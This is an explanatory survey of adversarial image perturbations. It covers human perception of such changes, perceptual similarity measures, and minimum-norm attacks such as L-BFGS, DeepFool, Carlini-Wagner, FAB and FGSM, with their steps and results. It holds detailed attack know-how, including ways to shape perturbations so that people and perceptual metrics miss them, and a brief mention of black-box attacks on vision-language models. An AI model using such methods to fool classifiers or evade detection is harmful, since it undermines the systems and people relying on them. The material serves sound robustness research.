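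*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) studies attacks on models that handle both images and text. Participants flagged only 27.4% of perturbed images at a perturbation budget of 8 and 42% at 16. A second test compared four attacks, all at a budget of 16. Participants saw ten images from each attack and chose the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two.

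These percentages rank the attacks but don't show that the least conspicuous ones were close to invisible. All 40 images were perturbed and participants had to choose half, so the average had to be 50% however visible the changes were. An equal L-infinity budget doesn't guarantee an equal MSE, so part of the gap between attacks may come from differences in MSE.

The placement of a change can affect its visibility as much as its size does. *IAP* (2025) describes a method that chooses where to put an adversarial patch, a small altered region, and shapes it to be hard to see. When comparing pairs of images, 28 people with a machine-learning background detected 4.2% of its patches and 94.5% of those made by an older method.

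### Whether invisible perturbations affect people

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations designed to fool neural networks also mislead people. They built perturbations against ten networks at once and blurred the networks' inputs to imitate the eye. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 32 grey levels, an MSE of up to 0.016, which was large enough to notice.

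As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. This kept the MSE the same, because they had already narrowed the images' brightness range to prevent clipping. The upright perturbations fooled 57% to 89% of the time when tested on networks that hadn't been used to make them, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of those networks' answers. The effect on people was much smaller, but in the cat and dog trials, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one.

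Some of the extra mistakes might have come from perturbations covering useful details. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues showed participants images that belonged to neither of the classes they could choose from, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". Participants chose the targeted class more often than chance, which wouldn't happen if the perturbation only degraded the image. The perturbations generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time.

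Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found an effect when people had unlimited time and the perturbations were much smaller. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, each perturbed towards a different class, and were asked, for example, which of two omelette pictures looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 grey levels, or an MSE of up to 0.000062, they chose the version perturbed towards the class in question on 52% of trials. The figure was 85.3% for a network not used to make the perturbations.

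A lean of two percentage points is small, but it was statistically reliable. It also depended on the question, since participants chose differently between the same two images when the target class changed. Participants still made relatively few errors when asked to classify single images at 16 grey levels. So the first premise is too strong if "no change" means no influence on people, but it is much better supported if "no change" means that people keep naming the same object.

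Researchers disagree on how closely human and machine errors match for more conspicuous images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone found that people could anticipate a network's labels for images including television-like static and collages of features. Dujmović and colleagues reply in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that agreement fell to near chance when they controlled the choice of images and the available answers. Most of the dispute concerns images that nobody would mistake for an unaltered photograph, so it has little bearing on small perturbations.

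### Measures designed to match human vision

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images x and y in small overlapping windows and averages the results. In each window it multiplies three terms, for brightness, contrast and structure:

$$\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

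Here μ is the average pixel value in the window, σ is the standard deviation (how much the values vary), and σ_xy is the covariance, which is high when the two windows vary together. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

Unlike the MSE, SSIM tolerates an even change in brightness and allows for texture that hides noise. If every value in a window rises by 0.1, from an average of 0.5 to 0.6, the MSE is 0.01. Only SSIM's brightness term changes, and the score is 0.98. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has the same MSE, but it lowers the score to about 0.67 in a window whose own standard deviation is 0.1. In a more textured window, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same noise gives a score of about 0.95.

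SSIM does not fix the problem of small movements. In Sharif and colleagues' comparison, the slightly transformed horse scored only 0.36. They also found that a picture of one animal scored higher against a picture of another animal (0.89) than against a noisy copy of itself (0.77).

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, designed the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) to deal with movement. PASS first finds the shift, rotation or change of perspective that best aligns the altered image with the original, then computes SSIM on the aligned pair. They count an image as adversarial only if the classifier is wrong and the PASS is above a threshold. That threshold may have to vary with the network and the dataset.

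PASS often disagrees with L-infinity distance. For one picture of a goldfish, an image with a largest change of 21 grey levels scored 0.341, while one with a largest change of 25 scored 0.986. But Rozsa and colleagues report PASS and L2 for four versions of a digit and eight of the goldfish, and within each set the two measures rank the images in the same order, apart from one tie in L2. All twelve images were made by changing pixel values in place, so they don't test the alignment step that distinguishes PASS from SSIM.

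Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares two images by running both through a neural network trained on photographs and adding up the weighted squared differences between the outputs of several layers at each position. Its developers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. LPIPS can therefore respond to textures and shapes that pixel-by-pixel differences miss. Its weakness is that adversarial perturbations are made to disturb the internal outputs of such networks. Sharif and colleagues quote an early remark by Goodfellow and his co-authors, who called adversarial examples "particularly disappointing" because researchers had been using distances between network features to approximate perceptual distance.

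Attackers can also optimise any of these measures. Sharif and colleagues did so with SSIM, raising or lowering it while holding the L2 distance fixed. *DASH* (2025) describes PerC-AL, an attack whose loss includes a standard measure of perceived colour difference, summed over all pixels. Another attack penalises changes to the broad shapes in an image, and a third removes fine detail that people can't see. All of them can make larger numerical changes where viewers are less likely to notice them. A good score on the measure the attacker optimised is weak evidence that the change is invisible, because the search may have found a flaw in the measure.

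Human ratings avoid that problem but cost more. *SCOOTER* (2025) presents a public test of imperceptibility for attacks with no distance limit, based on more than 30,000 ratings. Its early results suggest that attacks with high success rates are not the ones people find hardest to see. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses human judgement instead of a norm to guide the search for adversarial examples.

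### The case for keeping simple distances

Two researchers who compute the same Lp distance for the same pair of images will get the same number, whereas LPIPS depends on the chosen network and SSIM on a window size and constants. Goodfellow notes that norms are convenient to implement and to study mathematically, and a developer can prove that a classifier's answer is stable within a fixed L2 distance. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) treats the choice of norm as a technical point of little practical importance, except for deciding which direction to step in. Experiments by Sharif and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues make that view hard to maintain, at least when large perturbations are allowed.

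The better defence of using small distances is that they provide a necessary first test. A classifier that fails when no pixel value changes by more than one grey level has a serious fault, whether or not the distance measure matches human vision in general. Passing the test shows much less, because the classifier may still fail on a shifted or rotated image.

This defence works better for L-infinity than for the MSE, because a small MSE doesn't rule out a large change to a few pixel values. Reporting the L-infinity distance alongside the MSE would reveal such changes and takes almost no extra work. A limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value excludes both the white dot and the pineapple, although people can often still see the grain.

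## The smallest perturbation that flips a classification

The size of an image's minimal perturbation is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. *DeepFool* defines it with the L2 distance:

$$\Delta(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x+\delta) \neq F(x)$$

The corresponding MSE is Δ(x)²/n. To change the classification, an attacker has to go slightly past the boundary, so the DeepFool program lengthens its perturbation by 2%, which increases the MSE by about 4%. For a targeted attack, the relevant distance is to the nearest image that the classifier assigns to the chosen class, which can't be shorter than the untargeted distance.

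### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Take a linear classifier with two classes, which answers with one class when g(x) = w · x + b is positive and with the other when it is negative. A perturbation reaches the boundary if it brings the score to zero, which requires w · δ = −g(x). A perturbation of a given length changes the score most when it points along w or directly against it, and the change is then ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is therefore

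$$\delta^* = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|\delta^*\|_2 = \frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

Suppose the image is an MNIST digit, each of the 784 weights is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the score is 2. The length of w is √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8, so the distance is 2/2.8 = 0.714 and the MSE is 0.714²/784 = 0.00065. Each pixel value falls by 0.0255, or 6.5 grey levels, where the weight is positive and rises by the same amount where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.00255, and the 784 changes together lower it by 2. An attacker who altered only one pixel would have to change its value by 20, which is 20 times its full range.

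The formula leaves out the limits on pixel values. Most of an MNIST image is black, and a black pixel can't get darker. If 300 of the 784 pixels are black and have positive weights, the whole change in the score has to come from the other 484. Each of them must change by 0.041, which raises the MSE to 0.00105.

With more than two classes, the attacker applies the formula to each wrong class k in turn and takes the shortest distance:

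$$\|\delta^*\|_2 = \min_{k \neq F(x)} \frac{|f_k(x) - f_{F(x)}(x)|}{\|w_k - w_{F(x)}\|_2}$$

The class with the second-highest score isn't always the nearest. A class that trails the top score by 2 is at a distance of 0.714 if its weights differ from the top class's by a vector of length 2.8, but a class that trails by 3 is at a distance of only 0.5 if that length is 6.

### Why deep networks allow only an upper bound

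Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output 0 for a negative one. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is linear and the formula holds exactly. A network with 400 such units has up to 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, combinations of states, each with its own linear formula. Many of these combinations can't occur, but an exact method still has to rule out a closer image with a different classification in all the others.

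Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that finding the smallest perturbation that flips a classification is NP-hard for all but trivial classifiers, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as networks grow. Exact solvers exist for some ReLU networks, but they require too much computation for large networks trained in the normal way.

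Researchers use attacks to estimate the smallest perturbation that flips a classification, but a successful attack gives only an upper bound on its size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) warns that this bound may be useless if the attack is weak. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no smaller perturbation flips the classification.

*AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, calls attacks that work within a set distance "fixed-budget" and those that look for the closest adversarial example "minimum-norm". Minimum-norm attacks are harder because they have to both change the classification and shrink the perturbation. Gradient descent can't directly enforce a change in classification, since the predicted class switches abruptly and provides no slope to follow. The four attacks below are all minimum-norm and differ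 mainly in how they solve this problem.

### Box-constrained L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen class l. They replaced the requirement that the answer be l with the network's loss for that class, which is small when the network is confident in l:

$$\text{minimise} \quad c\,\|\delta\| + \text{loss}(x+\delta,\, l) \quad \text{with every pixel value of } x+\delta \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

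The constant c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation counts. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a value of c.
2. An optimiser called L-BFGS repeatedly adjusts all the pixel values to lower the sum. It uses the gradients from its recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing. Its box-constrained version keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.
3. The attacker checks whether the network now answers l.
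4. The attacker tries other values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that works.

The useful value of c must be the largest that still succeeds, because a larger c puts more weight on size and so gives a smaller perturbation. The published description instead specifies the smallest c that succeeds. The method would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, meaning curved upwards everywhere like a bowl. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the optimiser can settle on a perturbation larger than necessary.

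On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues measured the average RMS distortion at which the accuracy of a network on its training images fell to 0%.

| Network | Test error | Average RMS distortion | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight penalty 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 0.0038 |
| Linear, weight penalty 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Linear, weight penalty 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 0.020 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0.0034 |
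| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0.0042 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.0074 |

The autoencoder is a layer first trained to reproduce the digits, with a classifier on top. Each value in the MSE column is the square of an average, so it is a lower bound on the average MSE.

The weight penalty is a training term that discourages large weights. Flipping a classification required five times as much MSE for the linear classifier with the heaviest penalty as for the one with the lightest, but the heavily penalized classifier also misclassified 20% of the unaltered test digits. Shrinking every weight and constant by the same factor leaves the boundary between classes in the same place, so smaller weights alone don't explain the larger MSE. The penalty must also have changed the relative sizes of the weights and constants.

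For AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average RMS distortion over 64 photographs was 0.0065, or 1.7 grey levels. The MSE is 0.000042, about 80 times smaller than the lowest MNIST figure. The researchers' wording for MNIST leaves it unclear whether, for colour images, they divided by the number of pixels or the number of pixel values. If they divided by the number of pixels, the MSE would be a third of this figure.

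#### Comparison with random noise

The same table of results includes Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has an MSE of 0.09 if no values are clipped. That is 27 times the MSE that flipped every image for the network with two layers of 100 units, yet the noise made that network misclassify only 5% of the images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on either of the two networks with hidden layers of 100 or 200 units. In another test, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable but reduced accuracy only to 51%. The classifiers could tolerate large changes in most directions, and the attack had found one of the few directions in which the boundary was close.

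#### Transfer to other networks

Szegedy and colleagues then tested the images made against each network on all the others. The table gives the percentage that each network misclassified. The bottom row gives the error rates on unaltered training images, as a baseline for the other rows.

| Images made against | Linear, 0.0001 | Linear, 0.01 | Linear, 1 | 100 + 100 units | 200 + 200 units | Autoencoder |
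|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.0001 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, 0.01 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, 1 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| 100 + 100 units | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 200 + 200 units | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
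| None (unaltered) | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

The most heavily penalised linear classifier gets 21.2% of unaltered images wrong and 21% to 25% of the images in four of the five sets made against other networks, so those four sets barely affect it. Transfer is clear between some other networks. For example, images made against the network with 200-unit layers fooled the one with 100-unit layers 20.3% of the time, while noise with more than twice the MSE never did. Larger perturbations also tend to transfer better. The images made against the most heavily penalised linear classifier had an MSE of 0.020 and fooled every other network at least a third of the time.

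To find out whether transfer depends on shared training images, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other, then attacked the test images. The third network misclassified 5% to 6% of the images made against either of the first two networks, compared with about 2% of ordinary images. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to an RMS distortion of 0.1, nearly tripling the MSE, its error rates on the two sets rose to 43% and 22%. Noise of the same size produced an error rate below 3%.

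A minimal perturbation moves an image just past one network's decision boundary, so another network with a slightly different boundary usually still classifies the image correctly. The direction of the perturbation transfers between networks better than the exact distance.

#### A later repetition

Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, ran L-BFGS again with current software. On an MNIST network of the same design, with two layers of 200 units, the mean RMS distortion over 900 adversarial examples was 0.089, an MSE of 0.0079. This is almost twice the MSE from 2013. For VGG16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, the mean RMS distortion over 112 examples was 0.0107, an MSE of 0.00011. Two careful runs of the same method can therefore differ by almost a factor of two in MSE. The larger figures don't show that the networks were harder to fool,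 because the training runs, target classes and optimiser settings may all have differed.

### DeepFool

L-BFGS needs many runs for each image because the attacker has to search for c. DeepFool avoids the constant by treating the network as linear near the current image and applying the exact formula again and again:

1. Compute the score of every class and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
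2. For each wrong class, divide the gap in scores by the length of the difference in gradients. This estimates the distance to that class.
3. Move the image straight towards the nearest estimated boundary, by the estimated distance.
4. If the answer hasn't changed, repeat from the new position. If it has, stop and lengthen the total perturbation by 2%.

The attack usually needed fewer than three rounds. On one CIFAR-10 network it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, while L-BFGS took more than 50. L-BFGS also produced larger relative perturbations on average on all four networks where the researchers compared the two, which corresponds to an MSE roughly 10% to 70% higher.

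DeepFool stops as soon as the classification flips, even if it has moved the image farther than necessary. Suppose that the margin, the lead of the true class, falls as 2 − t − t² when the image moves a distance t in some direction. The margin reaches zero at t = 1. At the original image, however, it is 2 and falls at a rate of 1, so DeepFool estimates a distance of 2 and moves that far. The classification has flipped by then, so the attack stops with a perturbation twice as long as necessary and an MSE four times as large. DeepFool can also miss the minimum when the first step falls short. Each later step is the shortest from the image's current position, but the sum of the steps may not be the shortest path from the original. DeepFool's developers acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to find the minimum.

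### The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to minimising a sum, but changed almost every part of it. For a target class t, their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\!\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x+\delta) - f_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Big)$$

The penalty is the amount by which the target class trails the best other class. It falls to zero as soon as the target catches up, so from then on the optimiser works only on reducing the size. Here c multiplies the penalty instead of the size, and the attacker wants the smallest value that succeeds. The steps are:

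1. Replace each pixel value with ½(tanh(w) + 1), where w can be any number. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can change w freely.
2. Choose c and run Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, on w for up to 10,000 steps.
3. Raise c if the attack failed and lower it if it succeeded. Twenty rounds of this halving search bring c close to the smallest value that works.
4. If desired, repeat from random starting points near the original, to reduce the risk of settling on a poor solution.

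The researchers compared seven penalties on MNIST. With random target classes, the loss used in earlier attacks gave an average L2 distance of 4.35, while the penalty above gave 3.47, a 36% lower MSE. They traced the earlier loss's larger distance to the confidence scale. The gradient of that loss was about 500,000 times smaller at the original image than at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to move the optimiser away from the original image was therefore far too large later, when the optimiser needed to balance the penalty against the size of the perturbation.

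| Network | Closest wrong class: L2 | MSE | Random target: L2 | MSE | Hardest target: L2 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 0.0024 | 1.76 | 0.0040 | 2.60 | 0.0086 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.0000094 | 0.33 | 0.000035 | 0.51 | 0.000085 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.32 | 0.00000038 | 0.96 | 0.0000034 | 2.22 | 0.000018 |

Carlini and Wagner give mean distances on a scale of 0 to 1, so the MSE values are again lower limits. For ImageNet, the last pair of columns refers to the class that the network considered least likely. The attack succeeded on every image. The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, and images it already misclassified count as zero distance in the "closest wrong class" column. If a fifth of the tested images were already misclassified, the mean distance for the rest would be about 0.21 instead of 0.17.

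The researchers' own version of DeepFool needed average distances of 2.11, 0.85 and 0.91 on the same three networks. The corresponding MSEs are between 2.4 and 25 times those of their attack on the closest wrong class.

### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

Croce and Hein kept DeepFool's linear approximation and added ways to return towards the original image. Each round of their attack, called FAB, works as follows:

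1. Approximate the network as linear at the current image and find the nearest boundary, as DeepFool does.
2. Find the closest point on that boundary to the current image, and also the closest point to the original. Both calculations respect the limits on pixel values exactly. DeepFool, as Croce and Hein describe it, ignores the limits and clips the result afterwards.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points. The weight on the original's point is

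$$\alpha = \min\left\{\frac{d_{\text{current}}}{d_{\text{current}} + d_{\text{original}}},\; \alpha_{\max}\right\}$$

where the two distances run to the approximate boundary and α_max was 0.1 or 0.05. The approximation is only reliable near the current image, so the weight on the original stays small.

4. Overshoot slightly, to make a flip more likely.
5. If the answer has changed, record the image if it is the closest so far. Then move 10% of the way back towards the original and start the next round from there.

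After the last round, the attack searches the straight line between its best image and the original for a closer image that still flips the classification. It can also restart from random points at half the best distance found so far.

In the example where DeepFool stopped at a distance of 2, FAB would move back to 1.8 and approximate the margin again. The slope there is much steeper, so the new estimate puts the boundary at 1.14. Another round gives 1.0002, ignoring the small overshoot. On a real network, the attack can err in thousands of directions, so two extra rounds won't always bring it this close.

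Croce and Hein compared L2 attacks at five budgets on each of six MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, four of them adversarially trained. They measured accuracy under attack, so lower accuracy means the attack found more of the adversarial examples within the budget.

| Attack | Average remaining accuracy | Largest gap to the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 56.1% | 91.4 points |
| Carlini–Wagner | 45.1% | 65.4 points |
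| Projected gradient descent, 100 restarts | 44.9% | 64.8 points |
| FAB, 10 restarts | 36.4% | 8.4 points |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 35.6% | 1.6 points |

Projected gradient descent is a fixed-budget attack that takes repeated gradient steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one. The column of largest gaps matters most for estimating a minimal perturbation. In at least one case, DeepFool failed on more than 90% of the test images that another attack could flip within the same budget.

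The ranking did not hold on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, where projected gradient descent lowered accuracy slightly more than FAB did under L2, to 31.8% compared with 33.2%. FAB also takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes because it needs a gradient for each, so Croce and Hein propose targeting only the classes with the highest scores.

FAB also works better when a network's scores are very large. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and projected gradient descent left its accuracy at 90.2%. Dividing all the scores by a million doesn't change any classification, but the same attack then cut the accuracy to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with longer steps. The original scores had pushed the confidences so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradient of the loss to zero. FAB uses the ratio of a score gap to its gradient, which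 stays the same at any scale, and it cut the accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling.

### Median sizes on five networks

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge compared four attacks in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* and reported the median MSE for each over 1,000 images from MNIST, 1,000 from CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. The values below are in millionths, so 5.8 means an MSE of 0.0000058.

| Attack, any wrong class | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
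|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 42,000 | 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| DeepFool | 4,300 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 0.075 | 0.052 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2,200 | 7.5 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.076 |
| Boundary Attack | 3,600 | 5.6 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.065 |

| Attack, chosen class | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 4,800 | 30 | 5.7 |
| Boundary Attack | 6,500 | 33 | 9.9 |

The fast gradient method takes a single step along the gradient. The Boundary Attack uses only the classifier's final answers. VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are ImageNet classifiers.

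#### Checking the scale

Brendel and colleagues do not state the pixel scale for these results. It appears to be 0 to 1, although they describe their own attack with values from 0 to 255. On a scale of 0 to 1, the Carlini–Wagner result for MNIST is an RMS distortion of 12 grey levels, close to the lowest figure from 2013, which is 15. On a scale of 0 to 255, it would be 0.05 grey levels, about 300 times less than the 2013 figure. Carlini and Wagner's own results for networks of the same design are also consistent with a scale of 0 to 1. Their MSE is 0.0024 on MNIST and 0.0000094 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.0022 and 0.0000075 in Brendel and colleagues' results.

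The ImageNet columns agree less closely with Carlini and Wagner's results. For a random target class, the 5.7 millionths on VGG-19 is near the 3.4 millionths from their mean distance on Inception-v3. But for any wrong class on Inception-v3, the median is 0.076 millionths, a fifth of their figure. Part of the gap may come from comparing a median with a mean. Brendel and colleagues also don't state how they handled images that a network already misclassifies. Reporting two digits therefore overstates the certainty of the very smallest values.

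#### Differences between attacks

The single-step method needed about 5 to 20 times the MSE of the best attack, because the direction that is best at the original image is no longer best further along. The ranking of the other attacks is harder to explain. The Carlini–Wagner attack was best on MNIST, but DeepFool needed less MSE on CIFAR-10 and all three ImageNet networks, by up to a factor of three. Carlini and Wagner found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where DeepFool needed 25 times the MSE of their attack. The two groups used different implementations of DeepFool, and one took means while the other took medians. Brendel and colleagues also used the default settings for the Carlini–Wagner attack, and its steps may be too coarse for perturbations this small. Neither study settles which attack is better in general.

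Using more computation did not always produce smaller perturbations. On ResNet-50, DeepFool needed about 7 forward passes (computing the scores) and 37 backward passes (computing gradients) per image. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 of each and found larger perturbations. The Boundary Attack found perturbations close in size to both without using gradients, but it took 1.2 million forward passes.

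Flipping an image to a class chosen in advance takes a larger MSE than flipping it to any wrong class, and the difference is greater when there are more classes. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the MSE roughly doubled on MNIST, quadrupled on CIFAR-10 and rose tenfold on VGG-19. VGG-19 has 1,000 classes, so a randomly chosen one is unlikely to be among those closest to the image.

#### Differences between datasets

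The lowest MNIST median is about 40,000 times the lowest ImageNet median. Converting the best result for each network to an L2 distance separates two causes of this difference.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest median MSE, millionths | 2,200 | 5.6 | 0.19 | 0.075 | 0.052 |
| Pixel values per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 | 150,528 | 268,203 |
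| L2 distance | 1.31 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| RMS distortion, grey levels | 12 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.070 | 0.058 |

The distances for CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet networks are similar, so their MSEs differ almost entirely because ImageNet images have more pixel values to divide by. The distance for CIFAR-10 is a tenth of the distance for MNIST, which alone lowers the MSE by a factor of 100. MNIST digits are white strokes on black, and the network classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly, so the classes are probably much further apart than those of CIFAR-10 photographs.

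These networks date from 2017 or earlier, but small perturbations still flip ordinary classifiers. In Redgrave and Czajka's 2025 bird experiment, almost every correctly classified photograph had an adversarial example within one grey level, an MSE of at most 0.000015. Because the experiment used a fixed budget, this figure is an upper bound, and the minimal perturbations may be far smaller.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

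The attacks treat pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so saving the image rounds away any change smaller than half a level. The Boundary Attack's median of 0.29 millionths on VGG-19 is an RMS distortion of 0.14 grey levels. If every pixel value had changed by that amount, the saved image would be identical to the original.

Real perturbations vary from one pixel value to the next. If the changes followed a bell curve with this RMS distortion, about 40 of the 150,528 pixel values would change by more than half a grey level. Rounding would turn those changes into one full level and remove the rest. On CIFAR-10, where the RMS distortion was 0.60 grey levels, about 40% of the changes would remain after rounding. On MNIST, where it was 12 grey levels, rounding makes almost no difference.

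Rounding raises the smallest MSE that can flip the classification of a saved file, but it doesn't remove adversarial examples, because an attacker can plan for it. Suppose every pixel value has about the same effect on the score, as in the linear example. Changing 14% of the values by one full level then has the same effect as changing all of them by 0.14 levels. The MSE rises about sevenfold, from 0.29 millionths to 2.1 millionths, but the file stores the perturbation exactly. If some pixel values have larger gradient entries than others, the attacker can change those and needs to change fewer.

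Carlini and Wagner took this approach, solving the continuous problem and then rounding every pixel value. When the rounded image no longer fooled the classifier, they searched among whole grey levels, changing one pixel value at a time. This never failed, and their success rates count only images that still fooled the classifier after rounding. They note that earlier research had largely ignored the effect of rounding, which rarely matters for perturbations as large as 0.1 per pixel value.

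They also claim that on Inception-v3 they could produce any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of one grey level. Their results support this for the easiest wrong class, where the average L-infinity distance was 0.004, or one grey level. The average was 0.006 for a random target and 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels, for the least likely class. Changing a typical image's label to an arbitrary class therefore takes more than flipping the lowest bit, although an ordinary image file can still store a change of two or three grey levels.

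## Why a small perturbation is enough

A change of less than one grey level per pixel value can flip an ImageNet classifier, yet random noise with a much larger MSE usually doesn't change the answer. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that wrong answers lie in tiny pockets of image space. A random test image would almost never land in a pocket, but nearly every image would have one close by. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line even though there are some arbitrarily close to every point. Tanay and Griffin object in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) that the comparison doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange classifier. Later explanations replace the pockets with broad regions, but differ on why those regions are so close to most images.

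### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a linear classifier. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. He raises the score most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, ignoring signs, the score changes by

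$$w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

If ε is 0.01 and m is 0.1, the score moves by 0.8 for an MNIST digit and by 151 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. In both images, no pixel value changes by more than 0.01.

To extend this to neural networks, the argument needs a second premise, that networks respond almost linearly to small changes. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that developers choose units such as ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easier to train. If the premise holds, an attack designed for a linear classifier should also work on a network. Let J be the loss for the true class y. Close to the image,

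$$J(x+\delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}$$

Each term in the sum is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as its derivative. The best perturbation within the limit is therefore

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one gradient computation, and its MSE is at most ε².

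| Classifier (MNIST, ε = 0.25) | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout network is built from units that output the largest of several linear functions. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks, and FGSM fooled the average on 91.1% of the digits. An RBF network is far from linear because it gives a high score only near stored reference points. It also misclassified many adversarial examples, but with almost no confidence.

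The MNIST budget allows an MSE of 0.0625, about 18 times what L-BFGS needed on a small network. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits. On ImageNet, they show an example that changes each pixel value by only one grey level, an MSE of 0.000015. On CIFAR-10, they report an error rate of 87% at ε = 0.1, but they had preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε can't be converted to an exact MSE on a scale of 0 to 1.

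The success of such a crude attack is evidence for the second premise. The researchers found more evidence by moving one digit image along the FGSM direction and plotting its ten class scores. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε, whereas it would have disappeared almost at once if the adversarial examples lay in a tiny pocket.

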